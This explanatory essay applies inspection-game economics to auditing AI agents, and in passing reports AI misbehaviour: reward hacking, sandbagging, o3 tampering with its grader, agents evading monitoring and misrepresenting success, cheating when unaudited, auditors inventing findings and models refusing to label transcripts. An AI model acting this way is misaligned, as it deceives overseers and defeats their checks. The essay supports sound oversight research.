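von Stengel also showed that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side is planning or has already got away with, provided that penalties are proportional to gains. This makes the solution usable, because an inspector normally learns nothing about the periods it didn't inspect.

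If the marketplace can commit to these probabilities, the seller complies until the audit is used, then violates. In the three-week example, a violation still occurs half the time. But if the marketplace loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, commitment reduces its expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5. A platform can do better by deciding independently whether to audit each transaction, instead of giving each agent a visible quota of audits.

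### Training an agent and its auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues applied the inspection game to language models in training. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a thorough check. Both learn from rewards, so the auditor's behaviour changes along with the solver's.

In their basic model, the solver receives a reward r_A unless a check finds its answer misaligned, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. It also gets a bonus, Ω, for every misaligned answer. The bonus stands for whatever makes bad answers attractive, such as a training process in which people reward answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for checking one that turns out to be fine, and pays r_audit for every check. In equilibrium,

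audit rate = Ω ÷ (r_A − r_M)

share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit) ÷ (r_catch + r_fp)

The audit rate follows from the same deterrence condition, with Ω as the gain, r_A − r_M as the penalty and perfect detection. The formula for aligned answers contains only the auditor's rewards, so the paradox of penalties also carries over. Penalizing the auditor for false alarms, meaning checks that find nothing, lowers the share of aligned answers. If the auditor gains 100 for a catch and loses 2 for each check, 98% of answers are aligned. Adding a penalty of 50 for each false alarm makes the auditor so reluctant to check that only 65% are aligned.

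A developer would ideally have a solver that is always aligned and an auditor that rarely needs to check. This isn't an equilibrium, because a solver that is never checked would collect the bonus. Training may not settle at the randomised equilibrium either, because the models change gradually, each adapting to the other's latest behaviour, and may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to hold the pair near the state the developer wants.

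They tested this on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in both roles. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the program and either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or abstained. Hidden tests then determined whether the program was correct. The researchers scored each outcome by how desirable it was:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
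| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, auditor exposes it | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

These scores measured success and were separate from the training rewards. The rewards came from a library of eight profiles. For example, one gave a larger reward for abstaining, and another for catching bugs. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked a profile, trained the solver for 75 steps with the auditor frozen, trained the auditor for 75 steps with the solver frozen, and scored the pair on tasks outside the training set. The controller was more likely to pick profiles that had recently scored well, but its choices were partly random so that it would retry the others.

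The researchers compared this with three baselines trained for the same number of steps. One trained both models with simple rewards of 0 or 1, another trained both with the library's default profile throughout, and the last trained only the solver. Any wrong program the solver submitted counted as a hallucination. On 200 validation tasks, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with changing rewards. It ended at 60.8% with the simple rewards, 59.8% with the default profile and 62.2% with the solver alone. The headline reduction of 52% is relative to the default profile, the best baseline. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent programming problems, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards, 32% lower than the 84% with simple rewards.

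Most of this improvement seems to have come from declining to answer. When forced to attempt every LiveCodeBench task, the trained solver failed 85%, about the same as the original model. It chose well when to abstain, since it failed 99% of the tasks it would have skipped. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench tasks than the model trained with simple rewards, and scored lower on the researchers' own scale because it abstained so often.

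It is also unclear whether the controller's choices mattered. By the end it had used each of the eight profiles 8 to 11 times, and its estimates of their value were almost identical. Switching profiles at random might have done as well, but the researchers report no such baseline. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The run with the default profile is the most relevant to the inspection game. Midway through training, its auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and most errors went unnoticed. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as the inspection game, in which checking was no longer worthwhile because the solver had improved. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's validation answers were still wrong at the end. Under the default rewards, the auditor also lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for abstaining on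 a wrong program, so abstaining was the safest choice for an auditor that wasn't good at finding bugs.

### How to pay auditors

In the simple inspection game, paying a reluctant auditor more for catches reduces violations, and doubling the value of a catch halves the violation rate. But bounties can never eliminate violations, because auditors who depend on them for income need violations to find. At $100 a catch they need a violation rate of 2.5%, and at $1,000 they still need 0.25%. Bounties also tempt auditors to report violations that didn't happen.

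In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found a case in which bounties fail altogether. They modelled private auditors of AI companies, with each auditor choosing whether to invest in good detection tools. Investing leaves an auditor 1 unit worse off. In their main example, a good auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time and a poor one never does. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work.

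Under a bounty, a good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses its investment of 1. A poor auditor also catches nobody, but it has invested nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. The outcome differs from the simple game because these companies can see how good their auditor is and take risks only when it is poor. In the simple game, a seller can't tell whether an audit is coming, so it sometimes takes the risk and gets caught, and bounty hunters earn enough to continue.

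The alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies behave safely keeps all of it and ends up 0.2 ahead after the investment cost of 1. A poor auditor's companies behave unsafely, and the auditor loses the payment for missing it. Investing is now worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the cost.

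Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever was doing better. No auditors invested in the long run under bounties, but many, though not all, did when payments could be withdrawn. Auditors sometimes grew complacent after a period of safety. Change was also slow where most companies were unsafe to begin with, because even a good auditor missed a lot and lost much of its pay. *Both eyes open* (2024), the journal version, adds that spending more on bounties doesn't help, and that mixing the two schemes weakens the better one.

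Withdrawing pay works only if somebody discovers what the auditor missed. In the model, the government has to do this by monitoring AI incidents itself. Agarwal and colleagues propose an easier way to get the same information when training AI auditors. A judge would examine every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of those it passes. The selection would happen after the auditor had decided, and neither the solver nor the auditor would see it. An error found this way could count against both of them, so an auditor could no longer avoid penalties by never flagging anything. The researchers have not yet tested this arrangement.

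However, random rechecks become less effective as deterrence improves. Suppose the marketplace hires outside auditors, can't see whether they do the $2 of work that an audit requires, and rechecks 10% of the transactions they pass. If 1% of transactions are violations, rechecks will expose a missed violation about once in every 1,000 audits for an auditor who skips the work, and about once in 5,000 for a diligent auditor, who still misses a fifth of violations. The deduction for an exposed miss would have to be about $2,500 to make the work worthwhile. If violations fell to 0.1%, it would have to be about $25,000, and if they stopped altogether, no deduction would be large enough.

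The marketplace can avoid this problem by planting violations. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman showed that occasional violations arranged as tests can keep a monitor honest. If one audit in 100 contains a planted violation, a lazy auditor will miss all of them and a diligent one will miss a fifth. Deducting $250 for each miss is enough to make diligence worthwhile. The marketplace would also have to pay about 50 cents more per audit to offset the deductions diligent auditors incur through honest mistakes. With 10,000 audits a day, it would need 100 planted violations a day, and they would have to look just like real ones. Auditors would then have a reason to keep working even if every seller were honest.

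## What a random sample of activity can guarantee

A marketplace that audits a random 5% of its transactions will miss most individual violations, but it will probably catch an agent that keeps cheating. It can also establish a fairly tight upper bound on the rate of cheating. The table gives the formula for each guarantee, where k is the number of violations an agent commits and n is the number of audits.

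| Question | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are audits to catch one particular violation? | p × d | 4% |
| How likely are they to catch an agent that commits k violations? | 1 − (1 − p × d)^k | 50% after 17 violations |
| How common could violations be if n audits find none? | about 3 ÷ (n × d) | 0.1% after 3,750 audits |

### Repeat violators

Audits catch each violation with a probability of 4%, so an agent that commits k violations has a 0.96^k chance of escaping every time and a 1 − 0.96^k chance of being caught at least once. An agent that cheats once a day has a 50% chance of going undetected for 17 days and about a 5% chance of going undetected for 74.

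This assumes that each audit of a violation has an independent 80% chance of recognising it, but auditors' mistakes may follow a pattern. Suppose auditors always recognise four of five equally common kinds of cheating and never recognise the fifth. They still recognise 80% of the violations they audit on average, but audits will never catch an agent that cheats only in the fifth way.

### When a sample contains no violations

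If a share v of all transactions are violations, each random audit has a v × d chance of finding one. The chance that n audits find at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − v × d)^n. If 0.1% of transactions are violations, about 3,750 audits, costing $7,500, give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If 3,750 audits find nothing, the marketplace can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 0.1% of transactions, because a higher share would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. On a day with 200,000 transactions, there could still be almost 200 violations.

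When audits never miss a violation and the sample contains none, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this rule to put an upper limit on how often a side effect could occur if it never appeared in a trial. Dividing the limit by d accounts for violations that audits miss. If the sample contains one violation, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and if it contains two, about 6.3.

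For small samples it is better to use the exact limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error, 5% in the examples above. The paper applies the formula to a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

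Seven patients are enough only because 31% is so high. An agent that makes 20 transactions a day receives about one audit a day at the 5% rate. After ten clean audits, it could still be cheating in almost a third of its transactions. After a year of clean audits, it could be cheating in at most about 1%, if its behaviour has not changed during that year. The marketplace can therefore learn much more about all its agents together than about any one of them.

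The limit depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the size of the marketplace. If the marketplace grew to 2 million transactions a day, 3,750 clean audits would still bound the violation rate at 0.1%. But a sample large enough to measure cheating may be far too small to deter it. Deterring a $10 violation with a $250 penalty would still require auditing 5% of transactions, or 100,000 a day.

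The marketplace must also draw the transactions independently. Picking 188 agents and auditing everything they did that day might be easier, and would also cover about 3,750 transactions. But if some agents always cheat and the rest never do, 20 audits of one agent provide little more information than a few, so a clean result would show only that fewer than about 1.6% of agents cheat. Any clean result also applies only to the period sampled, because a model update could change thousands of agents overnight.

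### False findings

So far, we have assumed that every audit finding is correct. Suppose instead that audits wrongly mark 1% of compliant transactions as violations. The table gives the expected results of a day's 10,000 audits for different levels of cheating.

| Share of transactions that are violations | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 200 | 98 | 67% |
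| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |

When 0.1% of transactions are violations, a sample of 10,000 contains only ten of them. The auditors recognise eight, but they also wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 compliant transactions. A finding is then much more likely to be false than true, even though the auditors correctly clear 99% of compliant transactions. If agents commit fewer violations, the share of findings that are false rises, because there are fewer true findings but still about 100 false ones.

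False findings also distort estimates of how common violations are. The 108 findings amount to 1.08% of the sample, about eleven times the true share. If the marketplace knows its error rates, it can correct for them. With e as the false-positive rate, the expected number of findings is

n × [e + (d − e) × v]

and the marketplace can solve this for v. But it has to know e very accurately. If the real false-positive rate were 1.1% rather than 1%, there would be ten extra false findings, more than all the true ones.

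Public health officials face this problem when they try to show that a disease has disappeared. Handali and Pawitan (2012), in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, used the formula above to plan surveys for the pork tapeworm. Their test for people wrongly flags 4% of those without the parasite. A survey of 500 people must produce fewer than 15 positive results to show with 99% confidence that under 1% of people are infected. But a region with no tapeworm would produce 20 false positives on average, so it would pass only about 15% of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 5,000 tests, or about half as many if the test's false-positive rate is halved. They also found that reducing false positives did more to help disease-free regions pass than detecting more infections did.

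The same method can be used to calculate how many more audits the marketplace needs when the false-positive rate is 1%. Without false positives, 3,750 clean audits are enough to show that violations are below 0.1%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the marketplace would need roughly 100,000 audits for an 80% chance of showing this, even if no agent ever cheated.

### Second-stage review

The usual remedy is to examine each finding again, more carefully, before imposing a penalty. Suppose a human reviewer costs $50 a case, confirms 95% of true findings and wrongly upholds 5% of false ones. Reviewing 108 findings costs $5,400 a day, on top of $20,000 for the audits. The reviewer upholds seven or eight true findings and five false ones, which raises the share of penalties that are deserved from 7% to about 60%.

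Nearly all of that money is spent on clearing compliant agents, and each confirmed violation costs about $700 in reviews. This is a lot for a $10 violation, although the reviews also prevent 95 wrongful penalties a day. With review, it also takes only about 10,500 audits, rather than roughly 100,000, to have an 80% chance of showing that a marketplace without violations is below the 0.1% limit.

Some true findings are lost in review, which lowers the overall detection probability from 0.8 to 0.76. To keep deterring a $10 violation with a $250 penalty, the marketplace would have to raise its audit rate from 5% to about 5.3%. The extra audits would cost about $1,050 a day.

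These figures assume that the reviewer does not repeat the auditor's mistakes, which is doubtful when both are AI systems. If both are too charitable in the same way, the reviewer adds little protection. According to Semafor, one of METR's AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation failed to clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

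AI auditors can also raise false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With simple rewards, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewards that compared two investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false positives low.

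### How reliably AI systems audit other AI systems

The error rates above are hypothetical. Hall and Thompson measured real ones by testing how well AI models could find misbehaviour in the records of other AI systems. Most of their evidence came from METR's *MALT* (2025), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of these and found problem behaviour in 1,676 and none in the other 1,014.

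The tests focused on two kinds of misbehaviour. In reward hacking, an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or ignoring its rules. In sandbagging, it deliberately performs worse than it can. In its original tests, METR asked monitor models to score each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of one of these. A lower alarm threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless transcripts. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless transcripts were flagged, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

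Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. All the auditors recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the code that graded its work.

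Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Refusals could bias audits in practice, because if an auditor declines to label the most alarming transcripts, the remaining sample will make agents look better behaved than they are.

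The detection rates may overstate how often monitors would catch agents that try to hide what they do. METR had only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, and found no unprompted severe sandbagging. It produced most of the sandbagging by telling a model to underperform, then had another model remove mentions of the instructions from its reasoning. Many of these examples were obvious, and METR warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to recognise from a single transcript. Its monitors also missed some obvious reward hacking that staff found in other ways.

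The false-positive rate matters even more outside a test set, where problem behaviour is usually rarer. More than half of the transcripts that people reviewed for MALT contained problem behaviour, because METR had searched for it or prompted it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%. An auditor with METR's detection and false-positive rates for reward hacking, looking for one of these behaviours in the same sessions, would raise about 150 true alarms and 420 false ones. This is only a rough illustration, because the behaviours differ from those in METR's tests.

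These numbers help explain why Hall and Thompson trust AI auditors more with estimates than with individual cases. Known error rates can be used to correct an estimate, but not a single false accusation. With a detection probability of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, 10,000 audits would measure a 2% share of violations to within about 0.7 of a percentage point, but could not distinguish a 0.1% share from zero. For rare violations, even an estimate needs second-stage review or a much more accurate auditor.

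Correcting an estimate also requires measuring the auditors' error rates on the marketplace's own transactions. The marketplace can estimate the detection probability by planting violations, which it might already do to keep its auditors honest. If auditors recognise 80 of 100 planted violations, the true detection probability is probably between 71% and 87%, provided that real violations are no harder to recognise.

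### Acts that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent can copy the marketplace's customer database and publish it. If the marketplace audits a random 5% of actions afterwards, it has a 4% chance of discovering the leak, and by then the data is already public. Auditing every action afterwards would raise the chance to 80%, but still too late to prevent the leak. Random audits are more likely to catch agents that violate repeatedly, but this agent needs to act only once.

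A clean sample also cannot rule out such an act. One leak in 200,000 actions is a rate of 0.0005%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the marketplace would need about 750,000 clean audits, which is nearly four days of its agents' activity.

A penalty may still deter the leak, but if the data is worth $1 million to the violator and the chance of being caught is 4%, the penalty would have to be $25 million. Checking risky actions before they take effect is more promising. If 500 actions a day could expose customer data, auditing all of them in advance would cost $1,000 and stop 80% of attempted leaks. Random audits would still help find dangerous actions that the marketplace had left off its list.

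### Estimates that depend on secrecy

A random sample represents the rest of the marketplace only if agents behave the same way in audited and unaudited transactions, so keeping audits secret matters for measurement as well as deterrence. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, prove that if agents can recognise audits before they act, the estimate understates the true share of violations by at most (1 − p) × D. Here D measures how well agents can distinguish audited actions from others, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

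In the worst case, with a 5% audit rate, agents could cheat in every unaudited transaction and comply in every audited one. The estimated violation rate would be zero when the true rate was 95%. Auditing half of all transactions would still leave a possible gap of 50 percentage points, and a larger sample would only increase confidence in the wrong estimate.

The marketplace can avoid this bias by waiting until transactions are complete before choosing which to audit, since agents cannot react to a choice that has not been made. That works for routine sales, where a refund can repair most of the damage. For actions that need a check beforehand, the marketplace must either keep the selection secret until the agent has acted or check every such action.

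## Choosing whom to audit

So far, every transaction in the marketplace has had the same chance of an audit. A uniform rate requires no information about the agents and makes the share of violations easy to estimate. But some information about who might be cheating is usually available, such as what an agent reports, how it behaved last month or how it compares with similar agents. Audits that use this information can deter the same violations at a lower cost, if agents cannot easily manipulate the information.

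The marketplace can audit some transactions at higher rates than others and still estimate how many violations occur, as long as every transaction has some chance of an audit. It does this by dividing each violation it finds by the audit rate that applied. A violation found at a 5% audit rate counts as 20 violations, and one found at a 25% rate counts as four, before any correction for violations that audits miss.

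### Audits that depend on a report

Economists call it costly state verification when one party knows a fact, such as its own income, that another can learn only by paying for an inspection. Townsend (1979) asked in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* what contract two such parties would sign in advance.

Suppose the marketplace charges sellers a commission on their monthly sales but cannot see sales that buyers pay for elsewhere. A seller who expects no audit will report whatever figure costs it least, so all unaudited sellers pay the same amount. Only sellers with poor sales have a reason to accept an audit, because it can show that they owe less. Townsend found that the best contract of this kind requires an audit whenever income is below a cut-off, and only then. Ordinary debt works this way, since a lender collects a fixed repayment and examines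 the borrower's finances only after a default.

In a simple case, a seller's monthly sales are either $1,000 or $200, with equal probability, and the commission is 10%. After a good month, a seller owes $100 but could report a bad month and pay only $20, saving $80. An audit costs $10 and always reveals the true sales. The marketplace doesn't need to audit reports of a good month, because no seller gains by falsely reporting one. If 1,000 sellers are all honest, about 500 report a bad month, and auditing those 500 costs about $5,000.

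The marketplace does not need to audit every low report to deter lying. If a seller caught lying loses $400, auditing 20% of the low reports is enough to remove the gain from lying, and the cost falls to $1,000. Townsend showed, in a case with two income levels, that random audits can do better than his cut-off scheme, and he called this a major criticism of it. He also pointed out that with unlimited punishments, the audit probability could fall almost to zero, much as in Becker's argument. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) calls the two ends of this range Verify-All and Huge-Penalty.

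Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out efficient schemes for an auditor who chooses both the payments and the audit probabilities, when both sides are risk neutral. In these schemes, wealthier people pay more and are less likely to be audited. Audits are random, and some people receive a rebate after one.

Rebates help because they reward honest sellers without helping liars. Suppose the marketplace raises the commission on a bad month from $20 to $60, but gives a seller $360 whenever an audit confirms its low report. With an audit rate of one in nine, honest sellers still pay $20 on average. A liar pays $60 if it escapes an audit and $420 in total, as before, if it is caught. That averages $100, the same as it would pay by telling the truth. The marketplace needs only about 56 audits a month instead of 100. But a seller's commission now depends heavily on luck, which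 risk-averse sellers would dislike.

### Many agents and many possible reports

With more than two possible reports, the marketplace also has to consider which lie an agent would choose. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied this problem in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, for a population so large that no single agent affects the totals. Their motivating example is a US benefit programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Each agent has a private type, such as its true level of assets, and reports a type that may be false. The auditor announces an audit probability for each possible report and keeps to it. An audit always detects a false report.

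Suppose the marketplace pays agents a weekly bonus for the level of service they report, and the penalty for a false report is the bonus plus $30. The average return on a lie is the bonus minus the audit rate times the penalty. Agents that provide only basic service earn $10 by telling the truth, so the marketplace must keep the average return on every lie just below $10.

| Reported service | Bonus | Penalty if false | Audit rate that cuts the return on a lie to $10 |
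|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 | $40 | 0% |
| Fast | $20 | $50 | 20% |
| Premium | $30 | $60 | 33% |

If 600 agents provide basic service, 300 fast and 100 premium, this takes about 93 audits a week. A uniform rate would have to be 33% to stop false claims of premium service, and would take 333 audits a week.

Equalising the returns from the different lies avoids wasting audits. If the marketplace audited only 10% of the "fast" reports, that lie would return $15 and all the basic agents would choose it. Auditing more "premium" reports would then achieve nothing, because no liar would be making them.

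The return on a lie doesn't depend on the agent's true type, so the return on the best available lie acts as a threshold. Agents that would earn less than this by telling the truth all choose that lie, and agents that would earn more are honest. If the best lie is worth $15, basic agents would lie, while fast and premium agents would tell the truth.

The auditor can therefore search for a good policy by choosing where honesty should begin and which lie the remaining agents should prefer. For each combination, Das and colleagues make the returns on all the lies equal, except that the chosen lie pays very slightly more. The auditor's payoff changes linearly with this common return, so Das and colleagues need to check only the two ends of the range that keeps the same agents honest. The number of policies to compare grows with the square of the number of possible reports, which a computer can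 easily handle.

Sometimes the best policy allows lies, but in the bonus example doing so would lose money. If the marketplace stopped auditing "fast" reports and audited just over a sixth of "premium" ones, basic agents would claim to be fast and everyone else would be honest. That would save about 77 audits, worth $154 at $2 each, but cost $6,000 in undeserved bonuses. In simulations by Das and colleagues, tolerating lies was worthwhile when few agents had a reason to lie. When most agents were of the highest type, the best policy let every agent claim to be of that type.

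Das and colleagues assume that when more than one equilibrium is possible, agents will settle into the worst one for the auditor. In their two-type example, low types receive 1 if they are honest and 2 if they claim to be high types, with a penalty of 4 if an audit catches the false claim. At an audit rate of 25%, low types are indifferent between lying and honesty. The auditor's payoff is 1.875 if they are all honest but only 0.25 if they all lie, so a cautious auditor must choose a rate slightly above 25%. No rate is exactly optimal, because the auditor could always gain a little by moving closer to 25%, but the algorithm can get as close to the best payoff as the auditor likes.

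A fixed audit budget makes the choice of equilibrium more important. The 93 audits in the bonus example are enough if everyone is already honest. But if all 1,000 agents claim premium service and the marketplace can run only 150 audits, each agent has a 15% chance of being audited. A lying agent then earns $21, more than an honest fast agent, so no agent has a reason to change its report. This can happen with any budget up to about 167 audits, according to Das and colleagues' formula.

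Das and colleagues prove that, without a budget limit, an auditor gains nothing by waiting for the week's reports before setting audit rates, provided that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. No agent can change the mix of reports by itself, so each responds to the audit rates it expects, just as it would if the auditor had fixed them in advance. Adapting could still help the auditor avoid a bad equilibrium, for example by threatening to audit everyone if the mix looks wrong. But the auditor can achieve almost the same result with fixed rates set slightly above the level at which agents are indifferent.

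The proof may not apply to an operator that controls thousands of agents, because the operator could change the mix by changing all their reports at once. Das and colleagues leave finite populations and imperfect audits to later work, but they cover an auditor that does not know how common each type is. This auditor can try different policies over many rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero.

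In this model, higher penalties never hurt the auditor, because it can cut its audit rates in proportion, as in Becker's argument. This depends on the auditor committing to its audit rates in advance, since the paradox of penalties can arise otherwise.

### Audits that depend on past behaviour

Many violations do not involve a report that an auditor could check, but the marketplace can still use an agent's record. Harrington (1988) used this idea to explain why firms seemed to comply with environmental regulations most of the time although regulators rarely punished them. Heyes (2000) reports in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* that Connecticut regulators recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

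In Harrington's explanation, regulators divide firms into a lenient group and a strict group. They rarely inspect the lenient group, and they move any firm they catch violating into the strict group. Firms in the strict group can return to the lenient group by passing inspections. These firms have two reasons to comply, since a violation risks a fine and delays their return. Economists call the extra incentive enforcement leverage.

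Suppose each seller has one chance a week to cheat for a gain of $10, audits never make mistakes, and the marketplace can take at most $25 from a cheater. A uniform audit rate would have to be 40% to deter cheating. The marketplace instead audits 5% of the lenient group each week and moves cheaters it finds into the strict group without a fine. It audits 25% of the strict group each week, fines cheaters $25, and returns each seller that passes an audit to the lenient group with 20% probability.

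Sellers do best by cheating in the lenient group and complying in the strict one. A seller in the lenient group then earns $10 a week more than one in the strict group. Each week there is a 5% chance that the marketplace catches the lenient seller and a 5% chance that it releases the strict one, so the advantage lasts about ten weeks and is worth $100. A seller that cheats in the strict group gains $10 but faces an expected fine of $6.25 and gives up a 5% chance of returning to the lenient group. That chance is worth $5, so the seller loses $1.25 on average by cheating.

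| Policy | Average audit rate | Share of weeks in which sellers comply |
|---|---|---|
| Audit everyone at 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Audit everyone at just over 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Audit a fixed half at just over 40%, the rest never | 20% | 50% |
| Lenient and strict groups | 15% | 50% |

Nobody pays a fine in this example, because sellers cheat only where the marketplace responds by moving them to the strict group instead of fining them. Someone who looked only at the fines paid would therefore not see why sellers comply.

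Part of Harrington's puzzle may have come from poor data. Regulators usually class a firm as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, which estimated that only 3% of the pollution sources classed as fully compliant with air limits really were.

The two-group scheme also works less well when sellers differ. If a seller gains more than $12.50 from cheating, it will cheat in both groups. The marketplace would have to raise the strict audit rate to deter it, but it may not know how much each seller gains. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results do not necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs.

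Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) proposes a three-group scheme that can reduce tax evasion to an arbitrarily low level on a given budget. People caught cheating in the strict group move permanently to a third group, where they are audited every time. This threat is so serious that the strict group needs few audits. The marketplace could audit 20% of the lenient group and 5% of the strict group, and release anyone in the strict group who passes an audit. Sellers would comply while in the strict group, so the third group would stay empty. They would spend four-fifths of their time in the strict group, so 80% would comply in any week, at an average audit rate of 8%.

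Reducing the strict group's audit rate to 1% would raise compliance to 95% and lower the average audit rate to 1.9%, but only if sellers were extremely patient. By this calculation, sellers in the strict group would cheat if they discounted next year's profits by more than about 2.7%. An agent with a task to finish this week might place no value on next year's profits.

Mistaken findings are also a serious problem for Greenberg's scheme. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, point out that if audits sometimes condemn compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. With an 8% average audit rate and a 1% false-positive rate, about 2% of sellers would be placed there by mistake each year. Letting sellers appeal or leave the group would help them, but would also weaken the threat.

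Cason and Gangadharan tested the two-group scheme on 114 students, who chose repeatedly whether to pay a compliance cost or risk a fine. The strict group had a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300 experimental dollars, so the expected fine was 150. When compliance cost 200, theory predicted that students in this group would always violate if passing an inspection gave them a 10% chance of release, and never if it gave them a 90% chance. They actually violated 49% of the time with the 10% chance and 37% of the time with the 90% chance. In the last three of the seven rounds, these rates were 47% and 29%. A better chance of release therefore improved compliance, but much less than predicted. The researchers attribute this to imperfect decision-making, in which people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more money. They found no sign that risk aversion explained the result.

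The marketplace could also respond to a violation by inspecting the agent's past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment that compared this with inspecting violators more closely in future. Future inspections worked less well, because people could cheat until caught and then behave honestly while the extra inspections lasted. Inspectors often can't check past pollution once it has dispersed, but platforms can keep records of what agents did.

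In the original marketplace, with a $250 penalty and a 1% audit rate, an agent that cheats in all 20 of its daily transactions makes an average profit of $160. If every detected instance of cheating leads to an audit of the agent's other transactions that day, cheating 20 times loses money. The agent's best plan is then to cheat about three times a day, for a profit of about $15. These follow-up audits remove most of the profit from frequent cheating, but they don't deter an agent that cheats only once a day.

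### Agents that can start again

A record deters an agent only if the agent can't discard it. In the two-group example, a seller in the strict group would pay up to $100 to return to the lenient group. If it could register under a new name for $20 and start in the lenient group, it would do so as soon as the marketplace caught it. The strict group would be empty, and sellers would cheat every week. With a 5% audit rate, each seller would spend an average of $1 of its $10 weekly gain on new names.

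The marketplace can fix this by putting all new sellers in the strict group. A seller already in that group would then gain nothing by taking a new name. Honest newcomers would also be audited more closely, an average of five times over 20 weeks before release from the group. At $2 an audit, that would cost the marketplace $10 per newcomer.

This does not fully protect Greenberg's scheme, because a seller in the third group could still return to the strict group under a new name. In the version with an 8% average audit rate, a new name would have to cost at least $135 to keep sellers in the strict group honest, assuming they do not discount the future. The marketplace could avoid the problem by attaching each seller's record to its operator, if it can identify the operator.

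### Audits that compare agents with one another

An audit tournament ranks agents by how suspicious they look and audits those at the top. The marketplace might compare how many refunds similar sellers give, or how far their reported sales fall below its own estimates. A fixed trigger, such as auditing anyone with a refund rate above 5%, could produce far too many audits if a delivery company failed and everyone's refunds rose. A ranking keeps the number of audits constant and is unaffected by changes that hit all sellers equally.

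It also makes sellers compete to look honest. Suppose two sellers can each hide up to $100 of the commission they owe. The marketplace can audit only one of them, and a seller caught hiding money loses $1.50 for each dollar hidden. If the marketplace chooses at random, a seller gains $1 for each dollar hidden and loses an average of 75 cents, so both sellers hide the full $100.

Now suppose a seller's chance of being the one audited rises by one percentage point for each dollar it hides beyond what its rival hides. Hiding another dollar then makes the seller more likely to be penalized for all the money it has already hidden. In equilibrium each seller hides about $17. Each still has a 50% chance of being audited, and the marketplace still carries out only one audit.

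Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011) studied audit tournaments as a way to get firms to report their emissions to a regulator. In their laboratory experiments, participants reported more honestly in tournaments than under random audits that used the same number of inspections.

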